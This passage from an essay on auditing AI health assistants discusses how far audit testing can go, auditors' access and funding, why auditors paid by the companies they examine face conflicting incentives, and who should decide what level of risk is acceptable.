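The form should collect facts, and investigators should classify the incident, because a company has reasons to prefer one label over another. Calling an incident a coding error makes it look isolated and easy to repair, while calling it a known limitation makes it look like something customers accepted, as the two versions of Honda's bulletin suggest.

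### Scope, access and acceptable risk

One objection to auditing the function is that it has no natural end. A conformity audit ends when the auditor has checked every requirement, but nobody can check every way a specification might be incomplete. This objection is right for a general assistant as a whole. An auditor can examine ChatGPT as a source of health advice, but not for everything people might do with it.

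Within one use, the auditor can limit testing by starting with the worst potential losses and stopping when further tests uncover few new kinds of failure. The estimate based on triggers seen only once helps the auditor decide when to stop. The report should list the uses and conditions that nobody tested. A buyer who reads that the auditor tested no conversations in Spanish knows more than one who reads only "pass". The untested conditions will sometimes include one that later hurts someone, so an audit can reduce the need for monitoring but not eliminate it.

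A more practical objection is that auditors may lack the access and money they need. Gailmard and colleagues write that regulators have little technical expertise of their own and little insight into companies' systems. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for 2024, while Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. Private auditors can hire more experts, but the companies they examine usually choose and pay them, so an auditor that gives a client a failing result may lose that client.

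Anyone with an account can do some of the audit, such as varying the description of a symptom or running a trial with volunteers, if the company's terms allow it. But only the company can supply its training rewards, release criteria and usage figures. A refusal to supply these should count as a failed step, because otherwise a company gains by withholding the worst evidence.

There is good evidence that changing who pays auditors can make them more honest. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly selected a group of factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and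 the factories went on to pollute less. Pollution is easier to measure than an AI system's bad decisions about chest pain, but auditors chosen and paid by AI companies face the same incentive problem. Regulators could collect fees from the companies and assign the auditors themselves.

The hardest objection is that auditors have no mandate to decide how much risk is acceptable, because that is a political judgement. Suppose a health assistant gets 1,000 people to a doctor sooner for every person it wrongly reassures. If an insurer considers that an excellent trade and the family of someone who died does not, no measurement can settle the disagreement.

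This is a good argument against letting the auditor choose the criterion but a weak one against the audit, because somebody makes the judgement whether or not anyone measures the risk. If no public body sets a criterion, the company sets one when it releases the product, and the study of SEC filings gives reason to doubt that it will put much weight on harms that cost it nothing. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems largely judge for themselves what residual risk is acceptable. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can overrule a platform, and the platform can appeal to the courts.

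A health regulator could publish the criterion for a health assistant after consulting patients and emergency departments. The regulator might choose badly or give in to industry pressure, but people could see the number it chose and its reasons, and argue for a different one before the company releases the next version.
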